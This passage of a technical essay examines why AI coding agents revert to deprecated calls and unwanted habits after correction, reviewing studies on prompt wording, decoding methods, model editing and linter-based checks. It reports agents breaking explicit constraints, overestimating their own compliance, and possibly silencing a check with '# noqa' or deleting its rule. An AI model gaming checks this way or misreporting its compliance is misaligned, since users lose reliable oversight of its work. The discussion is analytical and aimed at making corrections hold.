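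| Agent lost earlier context | 4.30% |
| Agent's default overrode an explicit constraint | 2.44% |

The last row is the closest to reversion. It includes agents that refused to use an available model because their knowledge was out of date, and agents that added edge-case checks to a script meant to stay minimal. At face value, trained defaults caused about one episode in 40.

That figure may well be too low. A log rarely shows why an agent broke a rule. If an agent writes `np.trapz` after a correction and gives no reason, the episode would naturally get the residual label. If even a tenth of the residual episodes were really trained defaults, the total would rise from 2.44% to about 6%. One of the paper's examples of a constraint violation is an agent that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop, which could easily be a habit from post-training. The "lost context"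 category includes an agent that went back to an earlier interface style. And if a developer deletes an unwanted comment without saying anything, no episode is recorded.

The labels are also not very reliable. On a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's cause labels matched the labels two experts eventually agreed on 72% of the time, and the experts had initially agreed with each other on only 65% of episodes. A sample that size would contain two or three cases of a default overriding a constraint, too few to tell how accurate that label is. Errors could also inflate this category because it is so rare. If GPT-5.4 wrongly applied the label to 1% of the other episodes, those errors would make up about 40% of the category.

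Even so, I think the figure is some evidence that trained defaults are a minor cause of developers' complaints. Defaults would have to explain more than a third of the residual category to be as common a cause as unclear instructions. Many of the violations also involve unauthorised commands or changes much larger than the developer had asked for, where there may be no old coding pattern to return to. But the figure is a share of all complaints, so defaults could be rare among them and still be the main reason a corrected pattern comes back.

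### From one session to the next

The chance of misalignment in a session was 0.519 if the previous session on the same repository contained any misalignment, and 0.336 if it didn't. These figures alone don't establish that agents repeat the mistakes developers have just corrected.

The comparison can't establish that, because it counts any episode in the second session, even one unlike the episode in the first. Some repositories are harder to work on than others, and some developers complain more, so bad sessions would cluster even if no mistake recurred. Tang and colleagues did find that each type of problem was more likely than chance to follow itself. The effect was strongest for malformed commands and tool calls, which were 4.1 times as likely as usual in the next session if they had occurred in the current one. But constraint violations in consecutive sessions may involve different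 constraints.

A repeated mistake might not be a reversion either. A new session normally starts without the previous conversation, so the agent no longer has the correction in context unless the developer has put it in an instruction file.

### What a fair comparison would need

Tang and colleagues could not compare models, because SpecStory's files don't record which model the developer used and about 95% of the labelled responses in SWE-chat came from Claude models. Comparing separate experiments doesn't work either. Xu and Wu's agents, which ran on recent models, mostly complied when told to follow the code over an outdated file, while the much older Llama 3 8B mostly ignored Bae and colleagues' invented removals. The newer models are surely better at following instructions, but this gap is poor evidence of how much better, because Xu and Wu's instruction was reasonable while Bae and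 colleagues' was false.

A fair test would give every model the same true corrections and the same tasks, in the same agent software. It would also have to measure each model's habits without a correction, because these change between generations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models use an old call this often:

| | Without correction | With correction | Factor by which the correction cuts the odds |
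|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 95% | 30% | 44 |
| Newer model | 50% | 5% | 19 |

The newer model reverts much less, so a user would be right to prefer it. But it reverts less only because its habit was weaker to begin with, perhaps because its training data contain more recent code. Correction has a smaller effect on it than on the older model, so it could revert more when both models have an equally strong habit.

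For the same reason, the test should include library changes made after every model's training cutoff, as well as older changes and matters of taste such as comments and mocks. An improvement on the older changes alone could just reflect newer training data. The tasks should be new, since the Inverse Scaling Prize data have been public for years and are probably in training sets.

The effect of size needs a separate experiment because companies usually change the training data and post-training along with the size when they release a new model, so outsiders can't tell which change mattered. Testing families of open models that share their training data and differ mainly in size would be more informative, especially if researchers record probabilities as well as choices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues would have found no effect of size if they had looked only at accuracy.

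Finally, each run should continue well past the first compliant answer. An older and a newer model might both follow a correction in the first file and differ only in the tenth, and none of these comparisons between models would have detected that difference.

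## What makes a correction hold: prompts, decoding, retraining and automatic checks

Without a fair comparison of models, users have little basis for choosing the one that reverts least, but they can instead try to make corrections hold better in the model they already have. A remedy can act on any of the three factors from the fourth explanation: the odds from the weights, the effect of other text and the effect of the correction.

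Better wording and some changes to decoding strengthen the correction. Retraining changes the model's weights so that the old pattern becomes less likely. An automatic check catches the old pattern after the model has written it. The check doesn't make the pattern less likely, but it works even if no one knows why the model returned to it.

### Wording the correction

The instruction "Don't use `np.trapz`" is weaker than "use `np.trapezoid`, as in `area = np.trapezoid(y, x)`" for two reasons. It leaves the model to find an alternative, which may be its next default, and it puts the unwanted name into the context, where it can act as a cue. In Rana's test with one-word answers, the ban raised the banned word's probability in 27% of failures but also in 13% of successes, so naming the word can backfire but is often harmless. Rana suggests banning a whole category or describing what is wanted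 instead, but did not test either.

Leaving the unwanted name out of a correction may not help much. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), instructions to avoid a concept cut explicit mentions of it to zero, whether or not they named it. The models' answers still drifted slightly towards the concept, by about the same amount in both cases. In a coding session, the old name usually appears throughout the project's files anyway. "Use Y" probably helps mainly because it tells the model what to use instead.

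Results from coding agents don't show that bans fail more often than other rules. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with several turns each and checked 256 rules. Agents broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade or capped something and 23.8% of those that required something. But the two groups contained different rules, so a fair test would express the same rule both ways.

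Compliance depended more clearly on whether a rule opposed the model's habits. To find those habits, the researchers ran tasks with a rule left out and recorded what models did unprompted, though they labelled some rules by judgement. All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed a default. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, followed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of these. On average, models scored 5.8 points lower on the opposing rules than on all rules combined. Since the opposing rules account for about half of the verdicts, the gap between them and the remaining rules is roughly 12 points. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model helped to judge most of the verdicts, and in an earlier check its judgements matched people's only 69% of the time.

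A rule's format seems to matter less than its content. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) compared the same rules written as full sentences, short phrases and terse tags such as `[!Y]NO_TW` (don't use the styling library Tailwind). Compliance differed by no more than about three points. Models followed conventional rules over 99% of the time in all three formats, but rules against their defaults failed in 10 to 100% of cases, depending on the rule, with web styling rules failing most often. The models also overestimated their own compliance, so asking an agent whether it followed a rule is not a reliable check.

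An example helps most when the model doesn't know how to use the replacement, as the documentation experiments showed. When the model already knows the style, the written rule matters more. In the test by Zhu and colleagues where all existing code used the old style, the written rule alone succeeded in 59 of 60 trials, and adding an example raised that to 60. The example alone was less reliable because it didn't state that the new style took priority over the existing code. GPT-6 Sol adopted the new style in all 30 of its trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 8 of 30.

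*AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules from recorded agent failures, uses a format that covers most of what a correction tends to leave out. The NumPy correction would look like this:

```
When:      integrating sampled data anywhere in this project
Do not:    call np.trapz
Unless:    the code must also run on NumPy 1.x
Instead:   call np.trapezoid with the same arguments
Apply at:  writing or editing code
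```

Where a rule is placed can matter when it conflicts with another rule. In a smaller experiment with nine older models, Huang, Que and colleagues put opposing rules in different places. Rules in the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's message were equally strong, and all three usually overrode rules in descriptions of tools or skills. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that a rule worked in all 60 trials whether it was in the task description or the instruction file. Shortening or reordering the instruction file may help less than users expect. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which neither length nor order had a significant effect on compliance.

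Written guidance can also backfire. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents given only written guidelines misbehaved more in several categories than agents given none. The paper's explanation is that the guidelines called for careful, precise edits, but the agents had only coarse, general-purpose tools.

### Context-aware decoding

A user can't always strengthen a correction by rewording it, but the decoding software can amplify whatever effect it has. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call their method context-aware decoding. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, with the context and without it, and the software combines the scores:

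adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose, with invented scores and α = 0.5, that the model is choosing between the old call and the new one:

| | With the correction | Without it | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old call | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 × 5.0 − 0.5 × 6.0 = 4.5 |
| New call | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 × 4.6 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 6.4 |

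If the old and new calls are the only options, the adjustment raises the probability of the new call from about 40% under ordinary decoding to about 87%.

The difference between the two calls' scores is their log-odds. The correction lowered the log-odds of the old call by 4.6, from 5.0 to 0.4, so the old call was still slightly more likely. The adjustment multiplies the correction's effect by 1 + α. With α = 0.5, the effect grows to 6.9 and the log-odds fall to −1.9. Any α above about 0.09 would have made the new call more likely here.

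The method must therefore fail if the correction had no effect at that token, because there is nothing to amplify. If the correction made the old call more likely, as in the cases where Rana's ban raised the banned word's probability, the adjustment makes that call more likely still. The method should work best where the correction has some effect but the prior outweighs it.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on summaries, factual questions and proverbs with altered endings, but not on code. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of their models, with α = 1:

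| | LLaMA-30B, ordinary | LLaMA-30B, adjusted | FLAN-T5 11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5 11B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a new ending | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Passages with a swapped answer | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Original passages | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained a great deal. FLAN-T5, which had, gained much less and got slightly worse on the original passages, where there was no false answer to follow. Current coding models are closer to FLAN-T5 in their instruction training, so their gains may be small. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is a follow-up meant to prevent such losses.

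The adjustment can also promote a token that makes no sense. In the same example, a stray word from the correction's text might score 3.0 with the correction and −4.0 without it. Its adjusted score would be 1.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 6.5, just above the new call's 6.4, even though the model gave it a low score both times.

The method roughly doubles the computation for each token. It also needs the model's scores for every possible next token, which companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide. In a coding session, the software would have to compute the second set of scores with only the correction removed. If it removed the project's files as well, it would also amplify the influence of those files, including any old calls they contain.

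### Bans during decoding

A simpler approach is to make the unwanted text impossible to generate. The software can set a token's probability to zero whenever it would complete a banned pattern, however strongly the model favors that token. *TreeCoder* (2025) enforces such constraints while the model writes. Its constraint against comments reduced the search needed to produce programs by 6.5% without lowering accuracy. Two small models almost always added explanations despite instructions to leave them out, and a constraint against explanations raised their share of usable programs from near zero to over 30% for one and over 40% for the other.

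A hard ban suits comments because a program still runs without them. If a function call is banned, the model has to write something in its place, and the ban doesn't help it choose what. It may misspell the function's name or write the integration by hand.

A method called ReplaceAPI, from Wang and colleagues' study of deprecated calls, therefore supplies the new call itself. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The software searches each completion for calls on a list of deprecated functions. When it finds one, it deletes that call and everything after it, inserts the replacement, and has the model continue from there. The drawbacks are that the user can't watch the code appear as the model writes it, and that the model may give the new function the old arguments.

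### Editing the weights

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid these drawbacks by changing what the model has learned. They compared ten methods of *model editing*, which alters a small part of a model's knowledge without retraining all of it. They used three small code models and kept only prompts where the model had written the deprecated call in all three attempts. That left 82 pairs of old and new calls.

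They measured four things:

- **Effectiveness:** whether the edited model writes the new call in the same piece of code that the edit used.
- **Generalisation:** whether it does so in a rewritten version of that code with the same meaning.
- **Portability:** whether it does so in other real code where it used to write the same deprecated call.
- **Specificity:** whether it still uses the same functions as before in unrelated code.

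These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest of the three models with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Effectiveness | Generalisation | Portability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| ReplaceAPI (no edit) | 97.8 | 84.4 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

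MEMIT changes the layers where a model is thought to store a fact, such as who the US president is. It hardly worked, probably because many different pieces of code can lead up to the same call, whereas a fact has a clear subject. GRACE stores each edit in a separate memory, which the model uses only when the input closely resembles the original code, so the edits worked on that code and almost nowhere else.

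AdaLoRA trains small additions to the model's attention modules in every layer. Its edits carried over to new code much better, but they also changed which function the model used in half of the unrelated cases. Lin and colleagues' variant, AdaLoRA-L, first identifies the layers that matter for all functions and leaves them unchanged, which removed most of the side effects. An edit took about four seconds on average.

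On code that wasn't used in the edit, which is what a user cares about, ReplaceAPI's list of old and new names worked at least as well as editing the model with AdaLoRA-L. ReplaceAPI got the whole line right slightly more often in all three models (22.8% against 21.4% in Qwen2.5-Coder) and chose the right function far more often. The researchers conclude that AdaLoRA-L handles parameters better. That holds for the code used in the edit, where AdaLoRA-L got the whole line right in 63.9% of cases, against 22.8% for ReplaceAPI, but the model had just trained on those lines.

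#### Teaching a model a changed function

Learning a new name is easier than learning that an existing function has changed. In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn such changes. They had GPT-4 invent 161 updates to 54 Python functions, such as a `reverse` option for `numpy.argsort`, and write 670 programming tasks that call for them. A solution counted only if it passed its tests with the updated function and failed with the old one, so a model couldn't succeed without using the update.

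The researchers put the documentation in the prompt, trained the model on the documentation, or trained it on examples of the updated function in use. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first try. The last column shows scores on a sample of HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, before and after training on examples.

| Model | No update | Documentation in prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on examples | HumanEval |
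|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 39.8 → 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 | 49.3 → 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 | 67.1 → 37.3 |

Training on the documentation did not help, although the same text did help in the prompt. Training on examples worked best but badly damaged the general ability of two of the three models. Each of these results comes from a single update, while a library release may contain dozens. Part of the gain from examples came from practice with this type of task, since training DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 only on examples of unrelated updates raised its score to 9.6% in a smaller test.

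For stronger models, prompting was the better option. With the documentation in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.9% to 58.7%, about twice the best result any small model achieved through training.

*CODESYNC* (2025) uses real changes between library versions instead of invented ones. It collects real calls to the affected functions and has a language model write matching calls for the old and new versions. The 14 models it tested had trouble with the updates, and methods for updating their knowledge helped but did not solve the problem. *ReCode* (2025) trains two 7-billion-parameter code models on API updates with reinforcement learning, and uses an extended version of HumanEval to check whether the training harmed their general ability.

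In principle, rewards are well suited to changing a learned preference. If the new call earns 0.5 points more than the old one and β is 0.1, then by the formula from the third explanation, training cuts the odds of the old call by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, which leaves the correction a much weaker preference to overcome.

Retraining makes sense for a company that runs its own model and wants to remove a deprecated call everywhere. It is a poor way to enforce one user's preference, because the change would affect everyone who shares the model, and a developer who dislikes mocks in one project may want them in the next.

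### Checks outside the model

Programmers already have tools that catch old patterns, whoever wrote them. This configuration covers the NumPy case:

```toml
# pyproject.toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["TID251"]

[tool.ruff.lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
"numpy.trapz".msg = "Removed in NumPy 2.4.0. Call numpy.trapezoid."

[tool.pytest.ini_options]
filterwarnings = ["error::DeprecationWarning"]
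```

Ruff is a linter, a program that inspects code without running it, and here it reports any use of `np.trapz`. The same setting can ban an entire library. A type checker such as mypy compares each call with the functions the installed library declares, so it can report that NumPy 2.4.0 has no `trapz` without a rule written for it. Either tool would have caught the bad line in `summary.py` before anything called `mean_power`.

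The last line of the configuration fails any test that triggers a deprecation warning. This works only while the library still contains the old function, and only for code that the tests run. Some calls are also hard to recognise by name. A simple search can't tell the removed pandas `append` method from a harmless `items.append(x)`, because Python lists have an `append` method too. A type checker can tell them apart if it knows which variable is a data table.

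If the agent runs these tools itself, each error message is also a new correction. It appears right after the mistake, gives the exact line and can include the replacement, so it is clear where the correction applies. The agent may still fail to act on it, as agents often did in *MetaAct*'s science environment.

#### Rules turned into programs

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automatically turns written rules into checks. A language model reads the project's instruction file and writes a small program for each rule that a program can test. Some of these programs inspect code, some examine how files depend on each other, and some intercept commands. If a rule forbids `npm run compile`, an agent that tries to run it gets an error message citing that rule.

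Sharma tested this with GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. One group of agents got only the instruction file. The other two groups also got up to five rounds of feedback, one from Claude Opus 4.5 as a critic and the other from the checks.

| | Final code with no violations | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| With a model as critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
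| With automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The same checks produced both the feedback and the scores, which favours the last group. People who reviewed a sample of the violations that the checks reported in existing code agreed with only 83% of them. But agents given feedback from the checks also fixed more bugs, as measured by the projects' own tests. Extra rounds alone can't explain the improvement, because agents given feedback from the critic had just as many rounds and broke more rules than agents given no feedback.

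Checks enforce whatever the file contains, so an agent can't ignore an outdated line that it might otherwise have ignored. ContextCov also turns vague rules into strict ones, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project.

#### Proof for each rule

In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that attaches the relevant rules to each step of a coding agent's plan. The agent can't mark a step as complete until it has submitted evidence that it followed the strict rules, such as the relevant lines of code or a test.

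The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine substantial tasks under four conditions, for 36 sessions in total. Two software engineers judged which rules the agent had followed. A single violation anywhere in the session counted as a failure, so an agent that complied at first and then reverted got no credit.

| Condition | Rules followed |
|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% |
| Agent also marks steps as complete | 55% |
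| Rules also attached to each step | 68% |
| Agent also has to prove compliance | 80% |

Attaching the rules to the steps produced nearly half of the total gain without requiring any proof. This fits the idea that a correction has less effect when it is far from the code it applies to, although repetition could produce the same gain. The gain was much larger for rules about process, such as asking before a risky action (35% to 87%), than for rules about the code itself (59% to 75%), which are the kind most reversions break.

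Zoro used about four times as many tokens, and each task ran only once per condition. Ma and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to vague rules that the agent followed literally. In a separate study with 12 programmers, 13 rules went wrong in the first task, and 12 of them worked in the second after the programmers refined them.

### What a program cannot check

A linter can detect a forbidden name, but it can't determine whether a mock is needed. It can ban imports of `unittest.mock` in a folder of integration tests where the user wants only real components. In a folder where some mocks are useful, the ban would block those too.

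*Mutation testing* comes closer. A program deliberately breaks the code, for instance by changing the table name in a database query, and reports any test that still passes. The mocked test of `count_active` from the third explanation would still pass, so the program would report it. Mutation testing exposes mocks that hide faults, but not a harmless mock that the user doesn't want.

Automatic checks can enforce only some style rules. A linter can flag a catch-all error handler, and a search can find the typeface Inter in a web page, but neither can determine whether a comment is useful or a page looks generic. ContextCov uses a language model to check rules that need this kind of judgment, and it issues only a warning for violations because the model may be wrong.

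An agent can also satisfy a check without doing what the user wanted. Adding `# noqa` to a line makes Ruff ignore it, and an agent with access to the configuration could delete the rule. The final check should therefore run where the agent can't change it, such as on the server that tests code before a merge.

### Remedies for each habit

The evidence column refers to how well the remedy works, not to how certain the cause is.

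| Habit | Likely cause | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a removed or deprecated function | Strong prior or stale knowledge | Name the replacement and show it in a line of code; add a linter rule or type checker | Strong for naming the replacement; the checks catch nearly every direct call |
| Using a function's old parameters | Stale knowledge, with a familiar name that invites the old usage | Give the new signature and an example; run the code | Good for documentation, mostly from older models |
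| Importing a favourite library | Learned preference | Name the wanted library; ban the other import | Moderate for the instruction; the ban is reliable |
| Adding comments or catch-all error handlers | Probably post-training | State the rule and its scope; lint for error handlers; block comments during decoding | Moderate for instructions, thin for decoding |
| Reusing a default web design | Learned preference | Specify exact colours and typefaces | Weak, mainly the developer's own advice |
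| Writing needless mocks | Possibly rewards or a test environment without real components | Say which components must stay real; use mutation testing | Weak, as no experiment has tested such instructions |
| Copying an old pattern from nearby code or an outdated file | Other text in the context | Correct the outdated line; state which source takes priority | Strong for the first edits, untested over long sessions |
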